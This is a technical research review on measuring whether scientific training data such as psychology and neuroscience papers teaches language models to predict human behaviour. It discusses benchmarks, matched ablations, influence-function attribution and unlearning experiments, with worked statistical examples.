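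In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test with eight smaller models and 27 experiments. They replaced descriptions of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape". On average, the models then predicted worse than chance, so key-pressing patterns cannot explain most of their success. Participants' choices in Liu and Ding's four tasks may have been unusually easy to predict from their past choices.

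*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking that produces it. This is a serious problem for psychologists who want an explanation. It matters less to a developer worried about manipulation, because accurate predictions would help a manipulator even without a theory of the mind behind them.

Psych-101 is probably the best available test of whether a model can predict individuals, but most of its tasks are abstract laboratory exercises. The models also seem to capture little about how people differ from one another. In their work on Psych-201, Binz and colleagues added details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis to the prompt, but this barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. The predictions were apparently based on what people generally do and on the participant's earlier choices in the same session.

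### Forecasting what a study will find

Some tests have a model predict the average result of a study instead of one person's choice. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters.

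The newest results come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which gave models the published plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. For one study, on banning phones in schools, a model might have to estimate how much a ban changes a particular outcome for a particular group of pupils. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers.

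Forecasts like these could help someone choose the most persuasive message for a large audience, but they are less useful for manipulating one person. A model could also forecast well either because it has learned how people respond to a phone ban, or because it has learned from many similar studies how large their effects usually are. Comparing its errors with those of the average-effect guess accounts for only the simplest part of what it learned about effect sizes.

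BrainBench much more clearly tests knowledge of a literature. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The model's answer is the version on which it has the lower loss. The language models of the time averaged 81.4% accuracy, while neuroscientists averaged 63.4%.

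Very small models can also do this. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a model with 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text alone. With a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) built for the same text, the model scored 63% and roughly matched the experts. The standard error is about 3.4 points because the test has only 200 items.

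In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on the same kind of text in reverse also matched or beat the experts. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and still found no significant difference between forward and backward training. A model trained on reversed text is unlikely to be following the scientists' reasoning, so BrainBench scores probably reflect statistical patterns in the literature.

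If a developer used BrainBench as the target measure, neuroscience papers would almost certainly have a large removal effect. This would show that the papers help a model predict other neuroscience papers, but not whether they help it predict a person. The items on behaviour and cognition are somewhat more relevant than those on cells and molecules. Still, BrainBench is one of the few tests that very small models can pass, so a developer could use it to practise an ablation with little compute. Luo, Sun and Love planned to test whether adding text from nearby fields such as psychology changes the score.

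### When scores are too close to chance

A target measure is of little use until the model can beat chance on it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that an OLMo 2 model beat chance on false-belief stories only after training on 12.5% of its pretraining data. It mastered grammar much earlier, although the paper's figures for how much earlier range from 12 to 250 times.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same stories to compare OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, despite its much longer training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining. Running false-belief ablations on 1-billion-parameter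 models to save money would therefore probably show no difference between datasets.

Even a score slightly above chance may be too low to detect the effect of a single dataset. Suppose a model scores 53% where guessing gives 50%. Removing everything that taught it the ability would lower the score by 3 points. If one dataset supplied a fifth of the ability, removing it would lower the score by only 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, detecting that drop would take about 44 training runs with the dataset and 44 without.

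Attribution fails less visibly, because it ranks documents even when the model cannot do the task. If the model ignores what Ed saw, the gradient for the correct answer mostly reflects other ways to make "hall" more likely, such as training on more text about halls. Influence functions also can't identify the documents that would have taught an ability the model never acquired, because they cover only small changes to the finished model.

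A model can average near chance without guessing. With the "goes to get" ending, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averaged 52% over the true-belief and false-belief stories because it almost always gave the object's real location, which is right in the true-belief stories and wrong in the false-belief ones.

### Loss and its interpretation

When a model scores near chance, loss is often a better target measure than accuracy. If more training raises a model's probability for the correct one of two answers from 40% to 48%, its accuracy stays the same but its loss falls from 0.92 to 0.73. For the false-belief stories, a developer could measure how much the relative probability of "hall" and "study" changes when Ed doesn't see the move.

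But the loss can also fall for reasons unrelated to people, such as the model becoming familiar with the layout of the transcripts or less overconfident in its wrong answers. Even a perfect model of human behaviour would not reach zero loss on Psych-101, because people are partly unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly how low the loss could go. A change of 0.02 is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

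Oh and Gobet make losses easier to compare by measuring them from chance. On a task with *k* options, guessing has a loss of ln *k*. When they removed part of a prompt, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss after removal}}{\ln k - \text{loss before removal}}$$

The same formula also measures the effect of removing training data. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.693. If the complete model has a loss of 0.53 and the model without neuroscience has 0.55, *R* is 0.143/0.163, or 0.88, so removing neuroscience reduced the model's advantage over guessing by 12%. The formula is only useful when the complete model is clearly better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

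### Separating psychology from general weakening

Removing a large dataset may make a model slightly worse at everything, including reading the questions. To separate leakage from this general weakening, the developer can test the models on human-prediction items and on matched items that do not involve people, then subtract one drop from the other:

$$\text{leakage} \approx (H_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{without}}) - (C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}})$$

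*H* is the score on the human-prediction items and *C* the score on the matched control items. Suppose removing the psychiatry data lowers *H* from 70 to 64 and *C* from 72 to 70. *H* drops 6 points and *C* drops 2, so about 4 points of the loss in *H* are specific to predicting people.

Good control items have the same wording and length as the human ones. Rivière and colleagues wrote items that would work as controls for the false-belief stories, using the same passages but ending them with sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". These require the model to follow the story but not anyone's beliefs.

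A test of whether a model can predict people's choices could use an artificial agent's choices as a control. In one study of economic games, participants had to predict the choices of either people or an agent whose choices had similar statistics. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur correctly predicted people's choices 64% of the time but the agent's only 35% of the time.

The two sets should also be about equally difficult, but neither of these pairs meets that condition. Suppose that general weakening lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 on every item. A score of 50% would fall to 38%, while a score of 95% would fall only to 92%. If the control items were the easy ones, subtracting their drop would give a false estimate of 9 points of leakage. The developer can avoid this by choosing control items that complete models answer about as well as the human ones. It should use different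 training runs to choose the items and to measure the drops, so that lucky scores do not affect both.

The control items also should not themselves depend on the removed dataset. Questions about neurons would be a bad control for removing neuroscience data, because the score on those questions would fall too and hide any leakage.

Subtracting one score from another can add noise. If each score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds and the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The developer therefore needs as many runs as for a single score if the correlation is 0.5, and twice as many if the scores vary independently.

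### Hidden ability

A model can have learned a good deal about people and still do badly on a test, perhaps because the format is unfamiliar. A little extra training can reveal this hidden ability. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned a model with 600 million parameters on Psych-101, and its loss fell from 0.731 to 0.528, about as low as that of their reproduction of Centaur. Each of their models took 3 to 49 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Anyone with a copy of a STEM AI could do something similar.

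A developer should briefly fine-tune both matched models on the same human data and compare their scores after, for example, 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. If the model trained without psychiatry data catches up after 100 examples, removing that data achieved very little. If it is still behind after 10,000, the removal probably took away something harder to replace.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer a test's questions without teaching it to predict people. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 500 million parameters on 3,200 questions about stories, most of them about characters' beliefs. Its accuracy on a harder type of question, about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks, rose from 24% to 88%. They suspect that models can learn rules that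 fit the structure of such stories without simulating anyone's mental state. Two matched models could both reach 88% this way, even if one knew much more about people before fine-tuning.

The remedy is to fine-tune on some kinds of experiment and test on others, as Oh and Gobet did with models of different sizes. The table shows how much lower the loss was for a model ten times as large.

| Model family | Test experiments | Advantage before fine-tuning | Advantage after fine-tuning |
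|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Same as in fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 | New | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | Same as in fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 | New | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between large and small models on familiar experiments, but little of it on new ones. It may have the same effect on differences caused by training data, though nobody seems to have checked. If it does, a developer who tested only on familiar experiments could easily miss the effect of removing psychiatry data from training.

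It would also help to fine-tune another copy of each model on the choices of artificial agents, written up in the same format. If that alone restores the score on human choices, the model had already learned what it needed to predict them and only had to learn the transcript format.

### Models of genomes, brains and health records

A model trained only on DNA, brain scans or coded health records cannot answer questions in words, but its internal features may still contain information about behaviour. A developer can test for this by training a small predictor on those features.

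The developer needs data from people whose behaviour is known, such as genomes from people who have also completed the questionnaire on impatience. It runs each genome through the model without changing the model's parameters, and saves the features from one layer. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to predict impatience for most of the people, and tests the formula on the rest. This predictor should be small, because a large one could learn the relationship between genomes and impatience itself instead of using what the model has already learned.

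Then the developer repeats the procedure with an untrained copy of the network, which has the same design but random parameters. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual impatience, the contribution of training is

$$r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{untrained}}$$

The subtraction is essential because an untrained network can do nearly as well as a pretrained one, as happened with the brain scans. When Binz and colleagues used Centaur's features to predict the brain activity of people reading sentences, they included a similar control, a randomly initialised network of the same design.

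The differences will often be small. Common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in impatience, so even an ideal weighted sum of them could reach a correlation with impatience of only about 0.32, the square root of 0.10. With 1,000 test participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the developer may need to test many thousands of people to measure what training added.

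Features from health records may also reveal a patient's age, sex and hospital, which alone could predict who stops taking a drug. The developer should check whether adding the features improves a predictor that already uses those three facts. In genetic data, relatives should all be in the same part of the split, or the predictor may succeed by recognising families.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained network shows the effect of all its training. To measure the leakage from one dataset, such as the psychiatric records in a larger collection, the developer would have to compare the model's features with those of a model trained without that dataset.

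## What tracing social reasoning in an open 7-billion-parameter model found

The closest study to a search for psychology leakage is *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied attribution to a language model and its public training corpus to find which kinds of text support everyday social reasoning. They were not looking for leakage from scientific data, but the corpus contained about 61 million academic documents on science and health, and the appendices show how these compared with other text. The detailed single-model results below come from the paper's first version, published in June 2026. A revision in August added two more models.

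### Sorting a corpus into bins

The model was OLMo 3 7B, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains that attribution means little unless researchers know that the model trained on the documents they score. Researchers can check this for OLMo 3 because it is one of the few language models whose developer has published all of the training data.

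Without duplicates, the corpus has 1.26 billion documents, about 1.1 billion of which are web pages and PDFs. Matlin and colleagues used existing classifiers to sort these web pages and PDFs into 24 topics, such as Health, and 24 formats, such as Academic Writing. This gives 576 bins, one for each combination of topic and format.

The largest bin has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. A proportional sample would have included hardly any documents from the smallest bins, so the team took 10,000 from each bin, or all of them if it had fewer, for a total of 5.68 million. This sample can be used to compare average documents of different kinds, but it doesn't directly show how much each kind contributed to the model overall.

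The team then used TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients, to score every sampled document for its influence on four benchmarks:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA | MMLU Social Sciences |
| Science and engineering | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM |

ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions, and its social-science part includes psychology. The three benchmarks other than SocialIQA serve as controls. A document that helps only with SocialIQA is better evidence of a link to social reasoning than one that helps with all four, which may just make the model better at multiple-choice questions.

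Scores for single documents are very noisy, probably in part because Matlin and colleagues kept only about 8 kilobytes of gradient data per document, around a thirtieth of what Chang and colleagues had kept per passage. The team therefore averaged the scores within each bin and standardised the averages for each benchmark. A bin with a score of +1 is one standard deviation above the average bin. A negative score means only that a bin is below average, although the team usually interprets it as text that hurts performance on the benchmark.

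### Everyday social sense and textbook social science

SocialIQA drew on different bins from the other benchmarks. Across all 576 bins, its scores correlated at 0.06 with those for MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. *Capabilibara* (2026), a later summary from the team's laboratory, HCAI-Lab, gives the ARC-Challenge correlation as 0.21.

The other three benchmarks had much more in common with each other than with SocialIQA. The June paper gives the lowest correlation among the three as 0.76 in some places and 0.53 in others. Only 0.53 is consistent with the paper's overall measure of how much SocialIQA differs from them, and even at that lower figure SocialIQA is clearly the exception.

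Knowing social science and knowing how a friend would feel seem to depend on different text. The formats with the highest average influence on MMLU Social Sciences were Documentation (+2.4) and Academic Writing (+1.1). For SocialIQA, they were Customer Support (+1.1), Documentation (+0.4) and FAQ (+0.4). A developer who used only SocialIQA as the target measure could easily overlook the papers from which a model learns the findings of psychology.

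One bin stands out. It combines the topic Literature with the format Customer Support, an odd pairing that the team describes as short, chatty questions and answers of the kind a book club might produce. Matlin and colleagues report these scores for it:

| Benchmark | Score for Literature × Customer Support |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.8 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.3 |

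People discussing fictional characters may explain feelings and motives unusually clearly. But Creative Writing, the format that contains actual stories, had roughly average influence on SocialIQA. Book-club discussions may also score highly partly because they resemble the benchmark, which consists of short questions and answers about people.

Small, unusual bins can also produce extreme averages. The team ran the same analysis on about a dozen further social tests and treated six of them as its main additional evidence. On those six, Customer Support text about literature averaged +4.7, while Customer Support text about history and geography averaged −9.3, the lowest score the team lists. There is no obvious reason why the history and geography text should be so bad for social reasoning.

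Ai2 suggests that conversational writing may support reasoning in general as well as social reasoning. If so, removing such text from a STEM AI's training data could make the model worse at science. The evidence is thin, however. The book-club bin had a negative score for ARC-Challenge, and the score was still negative, though less so, on the questions the model answered correctly.

### How science and health text ranked

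Of the 20 most influential bins for SocialIQA, half contain conversations or personal writing, and half contain technical documents, tables, legal notices and tutorials. Health × Documentation ranked third, while question-and-answer forums about social life ranked ninth.

The table shows where three scientific bins ranked among all 576. A dash means that the bin was outside the top 20.

| Test | Health × Documentation | Science & Technology × Academic Writing | Health × Academic Writing |
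|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 3 | – | – |
| ToMBench (theory of mind) | 1 | 14 | – |
| NegotiationToM (negotiators' wishes and beliefs) | 3 | – | – |
| SimpleToM (what characters know) | – | – | – |
| PUB (implied meaning) | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| MMLU moral and humanities subjects | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| MMLU STEM | 3 | 11 | – |

The last two rows of the table weaken the evidence for psychology leakage. Technical health documents were the most influential kind of text for a theory-of-mind test, and scientific papers were in the top 20 for several tests of social understanding, but both ranked about as highly for school science and science exams.

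Technical documents about industries such as mining and manufacturing show the problem even more clearly. They ranked second for SocialIQA and first for the other three original benchmarks. They are unlikely to teach a model much about feelings, so they probably help with something that all the tests require.

The team reports enough numbers to subtract the general effect for scientific papers. Science & Technology × Academic Writing had a positive score on 12 social tests, averaging +1.99, and averaged +2.89 on the two science benchmarks. Papers therefore helped with the social tests, but by 0.90 less than with the science ones. This is evidence against scientific papers being a special source of social reasoning, but they may still contribute, because a paper can teach a model some psychology while teaching it even more science.

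Another result makes it less likely that health documents are a major source of social reasoning. The team calculated influence separately for the SocialIQA questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. Health × Documentation scored 4.6 lower on the correctly answered questions, the largest gap in that direction for any bin. If these documents were an important source of the ability, they should have scored higher on those questions.

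The rankings reflect the influence of an average document, and science has many documents. Science & Technology × Academic Writing contains 44 million documents and 14.4% of all the tokens the team sorted. Health × Academic Writing contains another 3.9% of the tokens. Literature × Customer Support has only 34,000 short documents. The Science & Technology category has about 1,300 papers for each of these, so its papers could have more influence in total even if each had a thousandth as much.

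When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their number of tokens, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from big technical and tutorial bins. Unfortunately, they do not name those bins or give their scores, and a developer would most like to know the total effect of a field.

The categories are also too broad to compare the life sciences. Science & Technology combines biology with physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering, and Health combines medicine with mental health, nutrition and veterinary science. Some of the influence of academic writing might come from psychology papers, which the developer of a STEM AI would already have removed.

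About a tenth of the training data has no scores because the team did not sort the arXiv papers, the Wikipedia articles, or the specialised collections of code and mathematics. The study therefore could not have detected whether a model learns about people from code comments, for example.

The program may have scored only the beginning of each long document. The listed settings for computing gradients include truncation and a length of 1,024 tokens, which suggests that the program cut off any text past that length. If so, it scored about the first fifth of an average health paper, and a remark about frightened patients in the discussion section would not have affected the paper's score.

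These tests are mostly about what people feel, know or mean, rather than what they do. The model correctly answered 68.5% of SimpleToM's questions about what characters know, but only 49.3% of its questions about how they behave, where guessing gives 50%. The team decided in advance not to rely on attribution where the model could not beat chance, so the results don't show which training data teaches a model to predict behaviour.

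### Making the model forget

High influence scores are only estimates, so Matlin and colleagues tested them with unlearning, which means further training meant to make a finished model lose what it learned from chosen documents. Each training step uses two gradients, one from the documents to forget and one from a broad sample of documents to keep. The program scales them to the same length and combines them:

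$$g = \frac{g_{\text{keep}}}{\lVert g_{\text{keep}} \rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}} \rVert}$$

Moving the parameters against *g* lowers the loss on the text to keep and raises it on the text to forget. The procedure changes only a small set of added parameters. It normally stops once the model predicts the unwanted documents as badly as the original model predicted scrambled versions of them. It also stops if the model loses too much general knowledge.

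For each of the 24 topics, the team made the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark. In a separate run, the team made the original model forget random documents from the same topic. Repeating this with three seeds gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark. The table shows how much further accuracy fell when the model forgot the influential documents than when it forgot the random ones.

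| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning (%) | Median extra drop (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3 | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA was modest but clear. There was little or no difference on the two MMLU benchmarks, and the random documents did slightly more damage on ARC-Challenge.

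The June paper says that the influential and random sets were the same size, but HCAI-Lab says that the random sets contained 1,000 documents. If HCAI-Lab is right, 200 influential documents did more harm than 1,000 random ones. That would make the result sound more impressive but the comparison less controlled, because the size of a set can affect how unlearning proceeds.

The experiment is evidence that TrackStar can find documents within a topic that matter more than usual for SocialIQA. It does not test whether the scores rank topics correctly, which a developer would need to know to choose between psychiatry and genetics data.

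The team made the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting Education & Jobs lowered the average score across the four benchmarks the most, and it lowered SocialIQA by 2.7 points. Literature had the highest influence score for SocialIQA. Forgetting documents drawn at random from the whole corpus lowered SocialIQA by about as much as forgetting a single topic did.

The topic runs may have put Literature at a disadvantage because they used only documents of at least 512 tokens. Documents in the book-club bin average 245 words, or about 360 tokens, so the filter probably excluded most of the text that attribution had identified as most important.

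Accuracy on SocialIQA may also be unusually easy to reduce. In other runs, Matlin and colleagues made the model forget documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by an average of 0.3 points, while accuracy on SocialIQA fell by 1.8. Comparing influential documents with random ones controls for the harm that any unlearning does. But forgetting documents that strongly influence any benchmark may still be particularly harmful to SocialIQA accuracy.

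To measure how specific the damage was to social reasoning, the team divided the drop on SocialIQA by the average change on the other three benchmarks. For documents about literature, the ratio was 8.6 when the team chose them by influence and 11.6 when it chose them at random, so influence scores did not make the damage more specific there. They did help in some of the team's other comparisons.

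### What happened when the model forgot science

The unlearning result most relevant to scientific data is in an appendix. The team made the model forget 2,000 documents from each topic in turn, then tested it on ToMBench questions about hints, social blunders and stories in which characters don't mean what they say. To account for the general harm from unlearning, the team subtracted the effect of a control run.

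Forgetting documents about social life lowered accuracy on these questions by 24.4 points, with a 95% interval from 10.8 to 38.0. The drop was 12.3 points under the paper's main scoring method. Forgetting documents about science and technology lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This suggests that scientific text was not an important source of the ability to understand hints and blunders. But 2,000 documents are a tiny sample of the tens of millions in that topic, and the procedure might not have affected what the model learned from the rest. The large effect for social life is also less certain than it looks, because the nine results it combines come from three seeds with three kinds of question each, so they are not nine independent experiments.

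Unlearning social life had no detectable effect on how the model answered simple false-belief questions, like the one about Ed and his keys. Either the model learned to answer those from other text, or the unlearning did not remove what it had learned. Attribution would not have shown which, because the influence scores for ToMBench had a rank correlation of about zero with the damage from unlearning. Unlearning social life did more damage than unlearning any other topic, yet the topic's influence score was middling. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and base their claim about ToMBench on the unlearning alone.

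### Why forgetting is a weaker test than retraining

Retraining OLMo 3 without 200 of its 1.26 billion documents would almost certainly leave its SocialIQA score unchanged. If unlearning the same 200 documents lowers the score by a point or two, unlearning must have effects that leaving the documents out would not. It changes the model until it predicts the documents badly, which can damage abilities the model learned mostly from other text.

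Unlearning can also hide knowledge without removing it from the model's parameters, and a little further training then often brings it back. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking.

Ai2 describes experiments on OLMo models in which knowledge that appeared more often in training was harder to erase. This complicates comparisons between scientific fields, because a small drop in performance after unlearning a field might mean that the model learned little from it, or that the same information appeared too often in training to be erased easily. In the same experiments, different measures of the side effects of unlearning could disagree as models got larger.

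These faults can inflate or hide a dataset's effect, so a drop after unlearning is not an estimate of the removal effect. It is still a useful check on attribution, because unlearning changes the model instead of only analysing its gradients. A developer could reasonably use it to decide which matched ablations to run first.

### The same method on other models

In the August revision, Matlin and colleagues repeated the study on two other 7-billion-parameter models with public training data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. The latter was trained on a corpus from the DataComp-LM project. Unlearning again damaged both models selectively, but the influential bins were specific to each corpus.

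A difference between corpora is not surprising, because Comma learned from the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed or public-domain text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists 30 sources, including research papers, code, books, encyclopedias and audio transcripts. If the corpus has few book-club websites, Comma could have learned little social reasoning from them.

If each model learned social reasoning from whatever suitable text was available, the sceptics are right that many sources can teach it. Some of the difference could also be noise in the attribution scores. In either case, a developer should not use the OLMo 3 results to decide what to remove from another corpus, especially a stripped corpus, which would lack most of the fiction and personal conversation that OLMo 3 could learn from.

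For the same reason, a low score in OLMo 3 does not show that a scientific field is safe to keep in a stripped corpus. It also does not show that removing the field would make no difference, because many papers with low individual scores can have a large combined effect.

### The missing experiment

None of the published experiments considered here directly tests whether particular scientific fields teach a model to predict people. Several include part of such a test. O'Brien and colleagues trained matched models with and without a scientific subject, but measured the models' knowledge of that subject. Zhao and colleagues left out whole datasets and measured coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Luo, Sun and Love trained a model on neuroscience alone, but tested it on the results of other neuroscience papers. Matlin and colleagues measured social reasoning, but they mixed the sciences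 together in their categories and did not retrain any models.

Papers on child development and autism often describe the standard false-belief stories in full, which would also complicate the missing experiment. If a model trained without those papers did worse on such stories, it might have lost some understanding of belief, or just familiarity with the test.

To investigate how models learn to handle false beliefs, Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend pretraining models on data selected to exclude the usual story formats. A developer comparing models trained with and without psychiatry data could similarly remove every copy of the test stories from both training corpora.

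## How well attribution scores predict the results of retraining

Attribution could replace matched ablation if its scores reliably predicted what happens when a developer removes data and retrains the model. Researchers have tested this on small models, which are practical to retrain many times, and the agreement between scores and retraining results ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Agreement is best for small changes to the data over short stretches of training, but a developer deciding whether to drop every neuroscience paper needs to predict the effect of a large change over an entire run.

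### The linear datamodeling score

A standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose random subsets of the training data, $S_1, \dots, S_m$, and train a new model on each. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its documents to predict the new model's result on the target measure *f*. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results:

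$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation, over } j = 1, \dots, m, \text{ of } \sum_{z \in S_j} \mathcal{I}_f(z) \text{ and } f(\text{trained on } S_j)$$

If no two results tie, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. Suppose an attribution method ranks five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the retrained models rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Perfect predictions score 1, and random ones average 0.

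Chance differences between retrained models can lower the LDS even when the attribution method is accurate. Suppose the choice of subset and the choice of seed each change the result by a standard deviation of 1 point. Even perfect predictions would then correlate at only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging four seeds per subset would raise this limit to about 0.89.

A high LDS can also mislead a developer. The score compares only the order of the predicted and actual results, so a method that predicts every effect at a tenth of its true size can still score 1. Random subsets also differ little in subject matter. If a corpus contains 10,000 neuroscience papers, a random half of the corpus will nearly always contain between 4,850 and 5,150 of them. A method could rank such subsets well and still badly mispredict the effect of removing the whole field. The developer would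 learn more from an LDS based on subsets that leave out entire fields.

### Why whole datasets are harder

In the earlier example with five 0s and five 2s, summed scores underestimate the effect of removing all the 2s. The model's only parameter is the mean of the data, which is 1. Removing all the 2s leaves only 0s, so the mean falls by 1. The influence estimate for removing each 2 is −0.1, and the five estimates add up to −0.5, half the true change.

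Removing *k* of the 2s changes the mean by −*k*/(10 − *k*), while the summed estimate is −*k*/10. As with a single 2, the estimate is wrong because it uses the curvature of all ten numbers.

If neuroscience makes up 5% of a corpus, a developer might expect an error of about 5%. It could be much larger, because the important quantity is *c*, the share of the curvature that the removed documents supply in the relevant direction. For a loss with constant curvature, and considering one direction at a time,

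$$\text{true change} = \frac{\text{summed estimate}}{1 - c}$$

A direction that encodes how dopamine affects impatience may have little effect on the model's predictions of text outside neuroscience. If neuroscience papers supply 90% of the curvature in that direction (*c* = 0.9), the true effect of removing them is ten times the estimate. This error can also rank two fields in the wrong order. A field with an estimate of 2 and a *c* of 0.9 has a true effect of 20, while a field with an estimate of 5 and a *c* of 0.1 has a true effect of about 5.6.

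Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, propose a partial correction. They keep the usual estimate of how far the parameters move, δ, but add a second term for the effect of that movement on the target measure:

$$f(\text{without } S) - f(\text{with } S) \approx \nabla f^{\top} \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H_f\, \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in S} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

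$H_f$ is the Hessian of the target measure. Every pair of removed documents contributes to the second term. When *f* is a loss, a pair's contribution is usually positive if removing the two documents would push the model in similar directions. Summed influence omits this term, so it treats near-duplicates as unrelated.

The correction barely improves the prediction in the example with the 0s and 2s. Suppose the query is the number 3, on which the loss is 2. Removing all the 2s raises the loss by 2.5, to 4.5. Summed influence predicts an increase of 1.0, and the correction adds 0.125. If the target is the mean itself, the correction is zero. Most of the error comes from underestimating how far the parameter moves, which the correction does not address. An older method tries to fix that underestimate, but it performed erratically in Heo and colleagues' tests.

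The researchers tested their own new method by grouping similar training examples, retraining without each group and comparing the results with the predictions. They did this for six combinations of small models and datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to predicting the strength of concrete. Summed influence correlated strongly with the retraining results in some combinations and almost not at all in others. The new method had the highest correlation in all six, exceeding that of summed influence by up to 0.67.

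Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven benchmarks was 66.9 after training on those examples, 63.0 after training on random ones, and 57.3 after training on the ones with the highest individual influence. The most influential examples tend to resemble one another, so training on them is repetitive.

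A developer could use the interaction term to look for overlap between fields. If the term were large and positive for neuroscience and psychiatry, removing both might have a much larger effect than the separate estimates suggest, which would be a good reason to test this by training models without either field. But the method was tested with small datasets and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether it works for whole fields of a pretraining corpus.

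### Short windows and full training runs

Scores can lose accuracy over a long training run as well as for large groups. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MathaMAGICal* with MAGIC, the most exact of the methods that follow the training run. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half invented arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. They kept 200 problems of the second kind for testing, and the larger model learned to solve all of them.

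MAGIC works backwards through the training run, and the gradient it carries grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over the 30,518 steps of a run with the smaller model, this growth made 44.7% of the scores infinite or undefined. When Lee and colleagues limited the size of the gradient, all the scores were finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

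The scores predicted retraining far better over short windows of training. The researchers took a saved checkpoint of the larger model, trained it for 100 more steps and attributed only those steps. To test the scores, they repeated the 100 steps 48 times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the new text. They did this at four stages of learning, and the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. A method that only compared gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS close to zero on most of the windows they tried.

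The windows have to be short for attribution scores to predict the results of retraining well. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps. It fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400.

Deng and colleagues explain that accuracy declines because these methods approximate the effect of each training step with a straight line, leaving small errors that add up over the remaining steps. The errors are larger when the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is higher. To measure this, they left one example out of one step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the change with the prediction. The rank correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for a small image classifier when they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its original value, and from 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, an early language model, when they cut it to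 a tenth.

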